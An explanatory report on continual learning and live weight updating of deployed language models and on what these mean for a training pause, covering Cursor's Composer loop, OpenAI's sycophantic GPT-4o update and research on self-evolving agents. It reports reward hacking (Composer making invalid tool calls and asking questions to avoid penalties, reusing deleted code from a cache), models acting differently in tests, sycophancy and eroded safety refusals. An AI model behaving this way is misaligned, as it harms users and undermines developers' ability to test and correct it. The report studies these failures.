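# Continual Learning and Online Updating of Deployed AI Models Under a Training Pause

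## What it means to update a deployed model, and what a training pause stops

An AI language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training changes these weights. For most language models, training has ended before release, so every customer of a given version has used the same weights. In continual learning, a system keeps learning throughout its life while retaining its earlier abilities. In online updating, a company changes the weights of a model already in service, either immediately or at short intervals, using data from that model's own use.

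A training pause is a commitment or rule to temporarily stop some or all training of specified AI models. People who discuss pauses usually think of training as a project that occupies a large cluster of chips for weeks or months and ends with a model. This description poorly fits a model that receives new weights every night.

### From random numbers to a released model

Weights are the strengths of the connections between a network's artificial neurons, and they start out random. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then works out which small change to each weight would have made the right token more likely, and makes those changes. Pre-training repeats this over trillions of tokens and is usually the largest stage of training. Along the way, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights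 at one moment. A checkpoint is a file that a company can load onto thousands of machines, give to a tester, or return to if a later version turns out worse.

Post-training is all training after pre-training. Some of it is fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. RL tends to work best on answers from the current version of the model (on-policy data), so existing answers become less useful as the weights change.

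These stages differ in data and purpose, but they all change the same weights. Nothing in the hardware marks where post-training stops and the updating of a deployed model starts. People therefore have to define where one training run ends and the next begins, and they disagree about the definition.

Size is easier to pin down. Engineers count floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic, and estimate them with a rule of thumb:

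- Training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- Generation FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Parameters here are the weights, and the active ones are those used to process a given token (many large models use only a fraction at a time). The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per weight. Training uses the same forward calculation, plus a backward one that finds how each weight should change. The backward calculation takes about twice as much computation, which gives 2 + 4 = 6. The rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text.

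A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Suppose it then serves a trillion tokens a day to customers, using 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the company trains it further each night on a billion tokens of that traffic. Each nightly update uses 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is a ten-thousandth of the compute used for the original training and 0.3 per cent of that used for a day's service. A full year of updates uses less than 4 per cent of the compute of the original run. A limit on the size of any single run would hardly restrict these updates, although they could still have a large effect on the model's behaviour.

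### Why released models have had fixed weights

One technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on new material. A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, and nothing in the basic training calculation protects the earlier learning as those weights change. Researchers first observed this in tiny networks over 35 years ago. Transformer's explainer *Teaching AI to learn* reports that it persists in large language models, with some evidence that it is worse in the larger ones.

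Remedies exist, and each has a price. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, a survey written mostly at the Chinese company Huawei, sort them by how they handle the trade-off between stability (keeping old skills) and plasticity (acquiring new ones). Replay mixes old examples into the new data, which means storing the old examples, sometimes against privacy rules. Regularization adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered before. In its best-known form, elastic weight consolidation, training minimizes

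loss on new data + λ × Σ importanceᵢ × (new weightᵢ − old weightᵢ)²

where λ sets how strongly the old skills count. The penalty works only as well as the estimate of each weight's importance. A further family gives new skills their own small set of trainable weights and leaves the main network alone; low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the common version, and Transformer notes that it suits small changes better than large ones. Other methods restrict the directions in which an update may move the weights. Jiang and colleagues add a difficulty that gets less attention: after many rounds of adaptation a model becomes worse at absorbing anything new.

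Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He now runs a company that builds continually learning agents, so he has a commercial interest in this being true, and no one has yet publicly demonstrated it in a language model at the scale of the leading products.

Even a complete fix would leave questions about trust. Transformer points out that if each user's feedback changed the weights immediately, malicious users could teach a model to be racist, and well-meaning ones could gradually undo its original training. Companies and their customers also want to know what they are running. "Modern AI relies on static weights to build trust," Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*; a model that kept learning could behave differently for different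 users. The abstract of *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote at the research conference CoLLAS, warns that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models also assume a single static base model and do not suit one that keeps changing.

### Four ways a system changes after release

An AI product can change even if each model it runs on has fixed weights. Most familiarly, a company periodically retrains the model, replacing a chatbot that knew nothing about last year's election with one that does. Jiang and colleagues distinguish two ways to produce the new version. A company can continue training from the old weights, as from version 1 to 1.1, or train a new network and carry over only the data and methods, as from version 1 to 2.

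Some developers update deployed models at shorter intervals, training them on what users do. The ranking systems for social-media feeds and online advertising have long worked this way, with recent clicks changing the weights that determine what appears next. The leading example among language models is Composer, the software company Cursor's coding model, which gets new weights as often as every five hours.

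Some systems change their weights while they process an input. The echo canceller in a video call does this on a very small scale, adjusting a filter's coefficients to the room while people talk. In language models, this is called test-time training. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, puts a small memory module beside a larger core model. The module updates its own weights whenever it receives surprising input, while the core's weights stay frozen.

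External memory does not change a model's weights. When Claude appears to remember a user from last month, the software around it has saved notes in a separate database and added them to the model's context. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes increasingly elaborate versions of this, in which the model decides what to keep or discard, and observes that "every capability for persistence lives outside the weights."

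Scheduled retraining keeps a product current, but it is not continual learning in the ordinary sense. A network retrained from scratch has its old abilities because it was trained on the old data again, whereas a continual learner has to keep them while learning something new. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a company can continually update the same weights and still ship versions. Jiang and colleagues recommend this approach for industry, with a series of numbered releases, each tested against the last and reversible. People also disagree about whether external memory counts as continual learning. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a 2026 essay, defines continual learning as updating a model's weights from deployment, which excludes external memory. Others care only whether the system gets better at its job.

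### What a pause on a discrete run relies on

A pause can work in the standard case, where a company is about to train a successor to its current model, because somebody has to decide to start the run. The run needs chips, data and a budget, and a board or a regulator can refuse before any of the work happens. The run also has an end, so a rule can permit runs already under way and forbid new ones, or limit the total computation a run may use. Because the run produces a finished model, testers can spend three weeks on a checkpoint, and their findings will hold for the model that goes on sale, since it has the same weights.

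When a model is updated every night, it is unclear how far a pause can still rely on training having a start that can be refused, an end, and a finished product to test. Refusing a start does little once the process is running, and somebody then has to interrupt a service that customers are using. A total counted from the first training step to the last is never final unless the rule divides the process into periods or adds the updates together. If testing takes three weeks, the report describes a model that is 21 versions old by the time testing ends. A pause is still possible, because a company can switch off an updating process and may find that easier than abandoning a half-finished run, but a rule written for separate training projects may not cover continuous updating.

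### How the question arose

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast published in April 2025, gives a concrete example of training that never ends. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, and says that "finishes training" is a bit of a misnomer for its model Agent-1, since the company keeps replacing it with partly retrained versions. In the January 2027 entry, "Agent-2 Never Finishes Learning", OpenBrain trains the successor model almost without interruption by RL on a growing collection of games, coding problems and research tasks. Every day it updates the weights to a new version, trained on data that the previous day's version generated. Agent-2 is mainly a tool for OpenBrain's own researchers, and the scenario does not describe it learning from the public, so a pause that covered only products on sale would not stop this training. The scenario is a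 considered guess and proves nothing about what companies will build.

Two months later, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, called the lack of continual learning "a huge huge problem" in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his production work and found that they did not improve with practice as an employee would. He compared prompting them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first wrong note and giving the next one written advice. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and expected "a broken early version" well before then. He thought this ability would matter so much because copies of one model could learn different jobs at the same time and pool what they learned, which no human workforce can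 do.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads Safe Superintelligence, compared a superintelligence to a gifted 15-year-old who knows little and goes out to learn a trade. Speaking on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he described deployment as a period of trial and error, "as opposed to you dropping the finished thing." Under this plan, much of the most important learning would happen after release, so a pause on pre-release development would not stop it.

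Researchers at the AI company Anthropic were more confident about timing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the summer of 2025 that the problem might be easier than it looked. Transformer reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei said that broad training, together with what a model picks up from the text in front of it, might be enough for most purposes; a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He also saw "a good chance" that continual learning would come within a year or two. But the one method he described was to let models read much longer texts at once, which does not change the weights. If the problem is solved that way, continual learning would be much less of a concern for a training pause than the word "learning" suggests.

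By late November 2026, public evidence had not confirmed Douglas's prediction, though a month of the year remained, "satisfying" has no agreed test, and companies do not publish everything they have. Patel's 2026 essay still described learning on the job as a future development. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, written after OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, described current continual learning as text files fed back to the model at the right moment, often clumsily. The essay *When Memories Get Good* is more favorable about the same methods and predicts that they will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

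Research on updating model weights has made small advances. Inc. Russia reports on Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology that writes practice articles and questions about new events and trains an existing model on them. Synapse raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on invented events set between 2030 and 2035 to 79.07 per cent, compared with 53.73 per cent for an alternative method. But updated models sometimes got exact figures wrong, and the researchers have not tried Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

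The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a preprint of 16 November 2026 in which researchers at six American universities gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, a set of graded maths answers and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. In its best session, the model's edit to itself raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. In five of the eight sessions reported under that protocol, the model ended by withdrawing its edit. The three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves, and The Rio Times found no independent replication. Each session also started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate as they would have to in continual learning. Still, the model changed its weights and improved without running a training program, so a pause rule that defines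 training by the usual software would not have counted this as training.

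## Cursor's Composer: new weights from user behaviour every five hours

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI models. SpaceX bought its maker, a start-up also called Cursor, in August 2026. The company trains some of the models itself, and it has updated the weights of two of them several times a day by training on users' behaviour. The smaller model, Tab, completes code as a programmer types. The larger one, Composer, is an agent that reads files, edits them and runs commands to carry out requests written in ordinary language. Cursor tried the method first on Tab, where a user judges a suggestion with a single key press.

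### Learning from a key press

Tab makes a prediction whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor. By 2025 it was handling over 400 million requests a day, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. When the model is confident enough, it shows a suggestion, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, had handled this problem with a separate filter. A programmer who examined the filter in 2022 found a small statistical model that used 11 features to score each suggestion, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and blocked any that scored below 15 per cent. Cursor instead changed the Tab model itself so that it would produce fewer bad suggestions.

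The reward is simple in outline. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is above zero exactly when p is above 25 per cent. A model trained to increase this reward learns to make suggestions above that level and to show nothing below it, and nobody has to build a separate estimate of p. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of the length of the suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.

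To turn rewards into new weights, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. The "policy" is the model, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The method relies on a theorem about how the average reward J changes with the weights θ:

∇J(θ) = average of [ reward × ∇ log π(action | situation) ]

Here π is the probability that the model gives to an action, and ∇ is the direction in which to move the weights. For each suggestion, the training program finds the change in weights that would have made the suggestion more likely, multiplies it by the reward, and averages the results over many suggestions. The update makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely.

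The theorem holds only if the average covers actions taken by the model being trained. After an update, the logged suggestions come from the previous model, so Cursor has to deploy the new version and collect data again. This took one and a half to two hours per step, or roughly 25 to 33 million requests at 400 million a day.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If users typed as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and saw far fewer unwanted ones. Tab had become better at judging when to suggest something, but these figures don't show that it wrote better code.

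### The five-hour cycle

An agent's work is harder to judge from a user's reaction, and Composer gets most of its skill from other training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two main stages. Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot with about a trillion weights, and continued its pre-training on a large amount of code. It then trained the model by RL on simulated coding sessions, using copies of the tools Composer has in the real product.

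A simulation can copy a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but the programmer is harder to simulate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this as the greatest difficulty. Other researchers are developing models that imitate users, but these models introduce errors of their own. Cursor instead trains on real user sessions, which it calls real-time RL.

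A cycle begins when Cursor serves a checkpoint to users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them. The editor records how they respond, producing billions of tokens of interactions, and Cursor's servers convert these records into rewards. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, describes the data behind the rewards as signs that a user was happy or sad about something the model produced. He declined to discuss the reward signal in detail.

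Next, a training program updates all of the model's weights, whereas many companies would train only a small add-on. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. These tasks are larger and vaguer than those in public tests. The median CursorBench solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts collecting data again.

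All this takes about five hours, so Cursor could release at most four or five versions a day. Jackson and colleagues do not report how many cycles ended in a release or how many checkpoints failed the tests.

Moving the new weights to the machines that serve users is a small part of the work. Each RL step changes the model only slightly, so Cursor sends just the differences between the old and new weights. In Composer 2's simulated training, these came to a few gigabytes, and Cassano says the live loop uses the same technology. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that runs much of this infrastructure, says swapping weights interrupts a server for around 30 seconds.

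### Why the data have to be fresh

As with Tab, Cursor keeps the cycle short so that the data stays on-policy, or nearly so. Even then, Jackson and colleagues write, the signal is noisy and progress shows only with large batches. Older data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

The noise comes partly from having only one attempt at each user request. In a simulation, Cursor can have the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and learn a good deal about what made the difference by comparing the good attempts with the bad. A user who asks for a bug fix provides only one session, which may have gone badly because the request was confusing or the user was in a bad mood.

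The need for fresh data also leaves chips idle in the live loop while users produce the next batch. Simulated RL avoids this wait because one group of chips generates sessions while another trains on those just finished, and engineers accept that the data are slightly out of date. Cassano calls the live method "pretty inefficient" because it lacks this overlap. Dzhulgakov describes it as "the cherry on top". It cannot produce a good model from scratch, because people will not use a bad one and so will not supply any feedback.

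The pace of updates also depends on how quickly users react. In early 2026 most of them reacted within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. When an agent works alone for half a day, the user's feedback comes half a day later, though it is more informative because the user is judging a finished piece of work. Cassano said that Cursor was shortening the interval between updates for the time being but would have to lengthen it again as tasks grew longer. A rule written in 2026 on the assumption that updates will only become more frequent could turn out to be wrong.

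### What the live test measured

Cursor measured the effect with A/B tests, comparing users who got a new version with users who kept the old one. For Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues do not report the number of users, the margin of error or the number of update cycles behind these results, so outsiders cannot work out how much a single cycle adds.

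These measures are also weak evidence of general capability. An edit may stay in place because it is correct, or because the user never looked at it closely. A model that attempts less will annoy people less, and one that writes shorter answers will respond sooner. All three results are good for Cursor's customers, but they could occur without the model being able to solve any problem it couldn't solve before.

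On CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 per cent, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. The technical report credits Composer 2's large gain over Kimi K2.5 to continued pre-training and simulated RL, both familiar kinds of training with a beginning and an end. These scores can't be compared directly with the rate of kept edits, which measures something different. Still, they suggest that the live loop, as Cursor ran it in early 2026, was a secondary concern for a pause meant to stop models from acquiring dangerous abilities. The loop matters more if the worry is how a model behaves, since small updates can change behaviour quickly, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in 2025.

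### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking occurs when a model gets a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in the live loop. Both arose from a gap in the rewards, much like Tab's deliberate reward of zero for showing nothing.

The earlier version of the loop discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a faulty command to read a file or run a program). Composer learned to make such calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. On a task that the model solves one time in five, a real attempt gets an average reward of −0.6, while a discarded example has no effect on training. Training never rewarded the broken calls, but it made real attempts at hard tasks less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions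 add up to one, the actions that were not penalised became more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures. Cursor does not explain in its post how it noticed the problem.

The other case was harder to recognise because asking clarifying questions is often good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not be penalised for code it had not written, so it began to put off risky edits by asking questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking instead of editing, so it did this more and more. The share of responses containing an edit would have fallen steeply if Cursor had let this continue. Cursor caught the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and then changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

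Jackson and colleagues argue that live users offer some protection. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people with work to do will complain, so each attempt at cheating "essentially becomes a bug report". That is plausible for faults users can see, but less so for an error in code that works today and fails in a month, because the user is satisfied and keeps the edit. The protection also depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in both of these cases it did not.

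Both cases also suggest limits to the test suites. Cursor says that monitoring caught the surplus of questions. Pre-release tests check for faults that somebody has thought to test for, and they run in a simulated environment. Cassano says that a model can sometimes detect that an environment is simulated and behave differently in it. Testing each checkpoint before release is therefore useful for catching a decline in coding ability, but less reliable for catching new habits.

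### Later versions and other developers

Cursor's later announcements emphasize simulation. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes RL on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, with written hints inserted at the point where the model went wrong. It does not mention the live loop. Reward hacking continued on the synthetic tasks in a more technical form. In one task, Cursor deleted a feature from a program and had the model rebuild it, and the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. Cursor found this with automated monitoring tools.

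Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, Cursor repeated its earlier recipe from those open weights. If so, the new model did not directly inherit the weight changes that live updates had made to earlier Composers, although Cursor could have reused data and lessons about the reward. Composer's live training would then be a series of short sequences of updates, each ending when the next major version replaces the model, rather than a single network learning continuously for years.

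Since then Cursor's model work has merged with that of SpaceX's AI division. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Grok 4.5 had been "trained alongside Cursor". Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the acquisition was complete and that it would have access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs. Cursor describes Grok 4.7 as having a larger base model and a longer RL run, weighted towards problems that take many hours. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the editor became Grok Build on 30 November. It is unclear whether the five-hour loop continued after these changes.

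Few other developers have disclosed anything similar for a language model. Elon Musk announced in February 2026 that Grok 4.2 would improve every week from use and feedback, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a post on a shop's blog. It is unclear from the announcement whether the improvements would come from new weights, new instructions or better software around the model. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, collects edit histories, prompts and responses to train its models, but it could be using them for ordinary retraining at long intervals.

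*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the team behind the open-source RL framework RLinf, describes the closest published imitation of the Tab loop, built around a free code editor plug-in. A suggestion counted as rejected if the user did not press Tab within ten seconds or went on to edit something else. The team did not have enough real users, so another AI model scored the suggestions from 0 to 10 instead. The average score of a model with 1.5 billion weights rose from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above that of a model from the same family that was twenty times larger but had not received this training. The experiment shows that the training loop works, but because an AI judged the suggestions, it does not show whether programmers would have liked them.

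RLinf's design is more informative about a training pause than its scores are. One component receives the data, another calculates the rewards, and a third updates the weights and sends them back to the service. None of them has to run all the time, because the service starts the training module when it needs an update, and the product works without that module.

### Where the loop can be cut

Composer's loop has the same separate steps, so Cursor could stop it at several points, with different results.

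| Step that Cursor stops | What ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | New user sessions no longer enter the training data | Training on stored sessions; RL in simulation |
| Reward calculation | The live loop has no scores to learn from | Storing sessions, which Cursor can score later; RL in simulation |
| Weight update | The loop produces no new version | Serving the last checkpoint; storing and scoring sessions |
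| Deployment | Users stay on one checkpoint | Changing the weights inside the company |

Stopping the weight updates is the most direct way to pause. Users would notice little at first, since the last checkpoint would keep answering requests. In this respect the loop is easier to halt than a system where using the model and training it are one process. For a complete halt, Cursor would also have to stop the simulated RL, which changes the weights too and, on the published evidence, adds more skill than the loop does.

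A freeze on deployment alone would protect users from untested changes but let Cursor keep training internally. It would considerably slow training on live user data, because all the data would still come from the old weights and would fit the newest model less well with each update. Cursor could give the new version to its own engineers, but they could not supply billions of tokens every few hours. Training in simulation would be almost unaffected.

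A regulator could also block individual cycles, because each has a starting point, a finished checkpoint and a moment when Cursor decides whether to release it. A ban on all new training runs could treat each cycle as a run and stop the next one within hours. A rule with a size threshold would not cover the cycles, or any other small and frequent updates, unless it applied to their combined total. Outside testers would fall behind even faster than with nightly updates, since Cursor could in theory release a hundred checkpoints in three weeks.

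One drawback of a halt is that it also preserves the model's faults. If a pause had begun while Composer was avoiding difficult edits by asking questions, Cursor could not have retrained it to stop. The company could have gone back to an older checkpoint or changed the model's instructions, if the rule allowed either. A weight freeze for a system like this should therefore specify which checkpoint stays in service and whether returning to an earlier one counts as a change.

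### What stored sessions are worth after a pause

If a pause stops only the weight updates, user data accumulate. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that the company does not train on a user's data while Privacy Mode is on, but may store prompts, code and editor actions and use them to train its models if the user turns it off. Cursor's *Privacy and data* adds that the mode is on by default for teams, so the accumulated data would come mainly from individual users and from teams that had turned it off.

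Such a stock of data would stay fresh during a pause, at least at first, because the model in service does not change. Every session comes from the checkpoint on which training will resume. After a 30-day pause, Cursor would have the equivalent of 144 five-hour batches, all on-policy. Statistical noise shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so an update calculated from the whole stock would be about 12 times less noisy than a normal one.

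The stored sessions would still support only one update, because once the weights changed, the remaining sessions would come from an older model. Engineers can take several careful steps on slightly old data, and Cursor's simulated training tolerates some delay of this kind, but a month of stored sessions cannot replace 144 rounds in which each version is trained on users' reactions to the previous one. A pause would therefore cost the live loop progress, and Cursor could recover only part of it quickly.

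Other kinds of training don't depend on fresh data. A model can learn to imitate good sessions whichever version produced them, and engineers can turn real requests into simulated tasks. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Cassano agreed that Cursor's position between programmers and models gives it enough data to train at close to pre-training scale. A company that stored sessions throughout a pause could begin its next large training run with better data than it had before the pause.

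A growing archive of user sessions does little harm if the pause is meant to give testers and regulators time, but if it is meant to hold back capability after it ends, the rule has to cover the data too. Privacy Mode shows that Cursor can already serve a user without training on that user's sessions, so a regulator could require the same treatment for everyone during a pause. Alternatively, it could let companies keep collecting sessions but require them to delete those sessions before training resumes. Deletion would have to come before training because deleting data does not remove its effect from a model that has already learned from it. JetBrains tells its users that it may keep using a model after deleting the data that trained it.

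## How small updates changed behaviour: GPT-4o in April 2025 and self-training agents

A pause that covers only new models would let developers keep retraining the ones already on sale. This gap matters because even a seemingly small update can change how a model behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It thought the change too subtle to announce, but was trying to undo it three days after the release began.

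A model's name doesn't reliably show whether its weights have changed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Each involved new post-training, but users knew every version as GPT-4o. According to *Nothing Lasts Forever*, a newsletter article on how quickly models are retired, Anthropic promises that a pinned version identifier always leads to the same frozen model, whereas OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna are levels of capability, and the checkpoint behind each can change.

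### What OpenAI changed in GPT-4o

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses this word for a model that pursues human approval above all else, for instance by exploiting quirks in the people who rate its answers. GPT-4o flattered its users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

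OpenAI builds GPT-4o updates from many small changes, which it tests separately and then combines. The April 2025 update included fresher data and changes to how OpenAI used user feedback and memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they made the model sycophantic.

One of the changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI scores each answer during RL on several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and popular with users, and the balance between them decides what the model learns. A simplified version with two signals shows how a modest shift in this balance can reverse the result:

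reward = (1 − u) × main score + u × user rating

Here u is the share of the reward given to user ratings. Suppose an honest answer has a main score of 0.8 and a user rating of 0.5, and a flattering answer has 0.6 and 0.9. With u at 0.2, the honest answer earns 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. With u at 0.4, they earn 0.68 and 0.72. Training favours the flattering answer whenever u is above one third.

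These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's posts do not give the real proportions. But the company believes that something similar happened, and that its changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier of the two posts, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user may give a comforting answer a thumbs-up and regret following it a month later. OpenAI also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the problem worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Neither post reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the company's view of the role of the thumbs data is an informed judgement rather than a measured result.

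### The tests it passed

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, including those of behaviour. In an A/B test, the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests focused on harm that a malicious user might try to do with the model, whereas sycophancy harms people using it in good faith. No pre-release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI was researching related problems.

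The doubts came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to its favourable numbers and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. A model that has learned to please the people who give these ratings will score well on them, so testing with more users would not have fixed this weakness.

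The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The edit reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday OpenAI began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. The faulty version was in use for up to five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users.

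OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only an impression. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It also said it would announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations, having concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch." In the posts, OpenAI named no outside body to check these commitments.

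The episode is good evidence that an update within an existing product can change how the model treats people. It is not evidence that such updates add dangerous abilities, since the new GPT-4o was more agreeable but not obviously more capable. OpenAI did not say how much computation the update took, though the figure would not have revealed much about the update's effect. The Rio Times describes an experiment in which MIT researchers had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights, and the model's score on 500 maths problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The edit may have brought out skill that the model already had, but a pause rule based on the size of a change would still have missed it.

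### Agents that train on their own work

At OpenAI, people chose the reward signals and decided to release the update. A self-evolving agent makes more of these choices itself, revising its own parts based on the tasks it has attempted. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, counts an agent as self-evolving only if it codes better after its revisions. An agent could meet this standard while getting worse in ways that coding tests do not measure.

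Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for such losses in safety. They call it "misevolution" when an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended or harmful behaviour. They tested changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow separately.

To study the effect of weight updates, Shao and colleagues compared four models trained with a method called Absolute Zero to the Qwen2.5 models they were trained from. The four models have 7 or 14 billion weights. Absolute Zero uses no outside data. A single model invents coding tasks and tries to solve them, and a program runs the code to check the answers. The model earns reward for inventing tasks at a useful level of difficulty and for solving them.

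The trained models were less safe on every test the researchers ran. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Before training, the two coding models had refused just under a third of requests for malicious software. Afterwards, the smaller one refused 0.6 per cent and the larger one 5 per cent. The self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a separate run of 200 training steps, tests every ten steps showed a gradual decline in safety.

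HarmBench has only 400 requests, so chance alone could produce a difference of almost 7 points between two versions, and the smallest fall on it proves little by itself. The SALAD-Bench results are more reliable because it has over 21,000 requests, and all four models lost between 5.7 and 9.4 points on it. These models were also not very safe to begin with, giving unsafe answers to about a third of HarmBench requests, which is a better reason for caution. Commercial models get much more safety training, which might hold up better or might mean they have more safety to lose.

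SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, had more mixed results. It trains on tasks built around its own recent failures. After training, the share of risky tasks that it carried out unsafely on a computer-use safety test rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent, and on phishing websites from 18.2 to 71.4 per cent. On tasks involving CAPTCHA checks, the rate fell from 44.4 to 12.5 per cent. Before training, the agent refused to add a horrifying picture to an ordinary video to frighten viewers on social media, but afterwards it opened the editing software and added the picture.

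### The same decline with fixed weights

Agents also became less safe when only the material around the model changed.

| What changed | Agent | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute Zero, 7-billion-weight coding model | Refusal of requests for malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | SEAgent, 7 billion weights | Risky computer tasks carried out unsafely | 39.5% | 55.3% |
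| Memory | SE-Agent, 480 billion weights | Refusal of requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, 72 billion weights | Refusal of requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

SE-Agent, a coding agent distinct from SEAgent, spent three rounds fixing real software problems and wrote down strategies that had worked. The same model had refused nearly every malicious request before, but when given these notes it refused just over half. In the workflow experiment, a search program spent 20 rounds trying changes to the order of the steps a model follows to write code. In the arrangement it selected, the model wrote three answers and combined them into one. This helps with ordinary coding, but the combining step favoured the most detailed answer, which for a malicious request tended to be the most harmful one.

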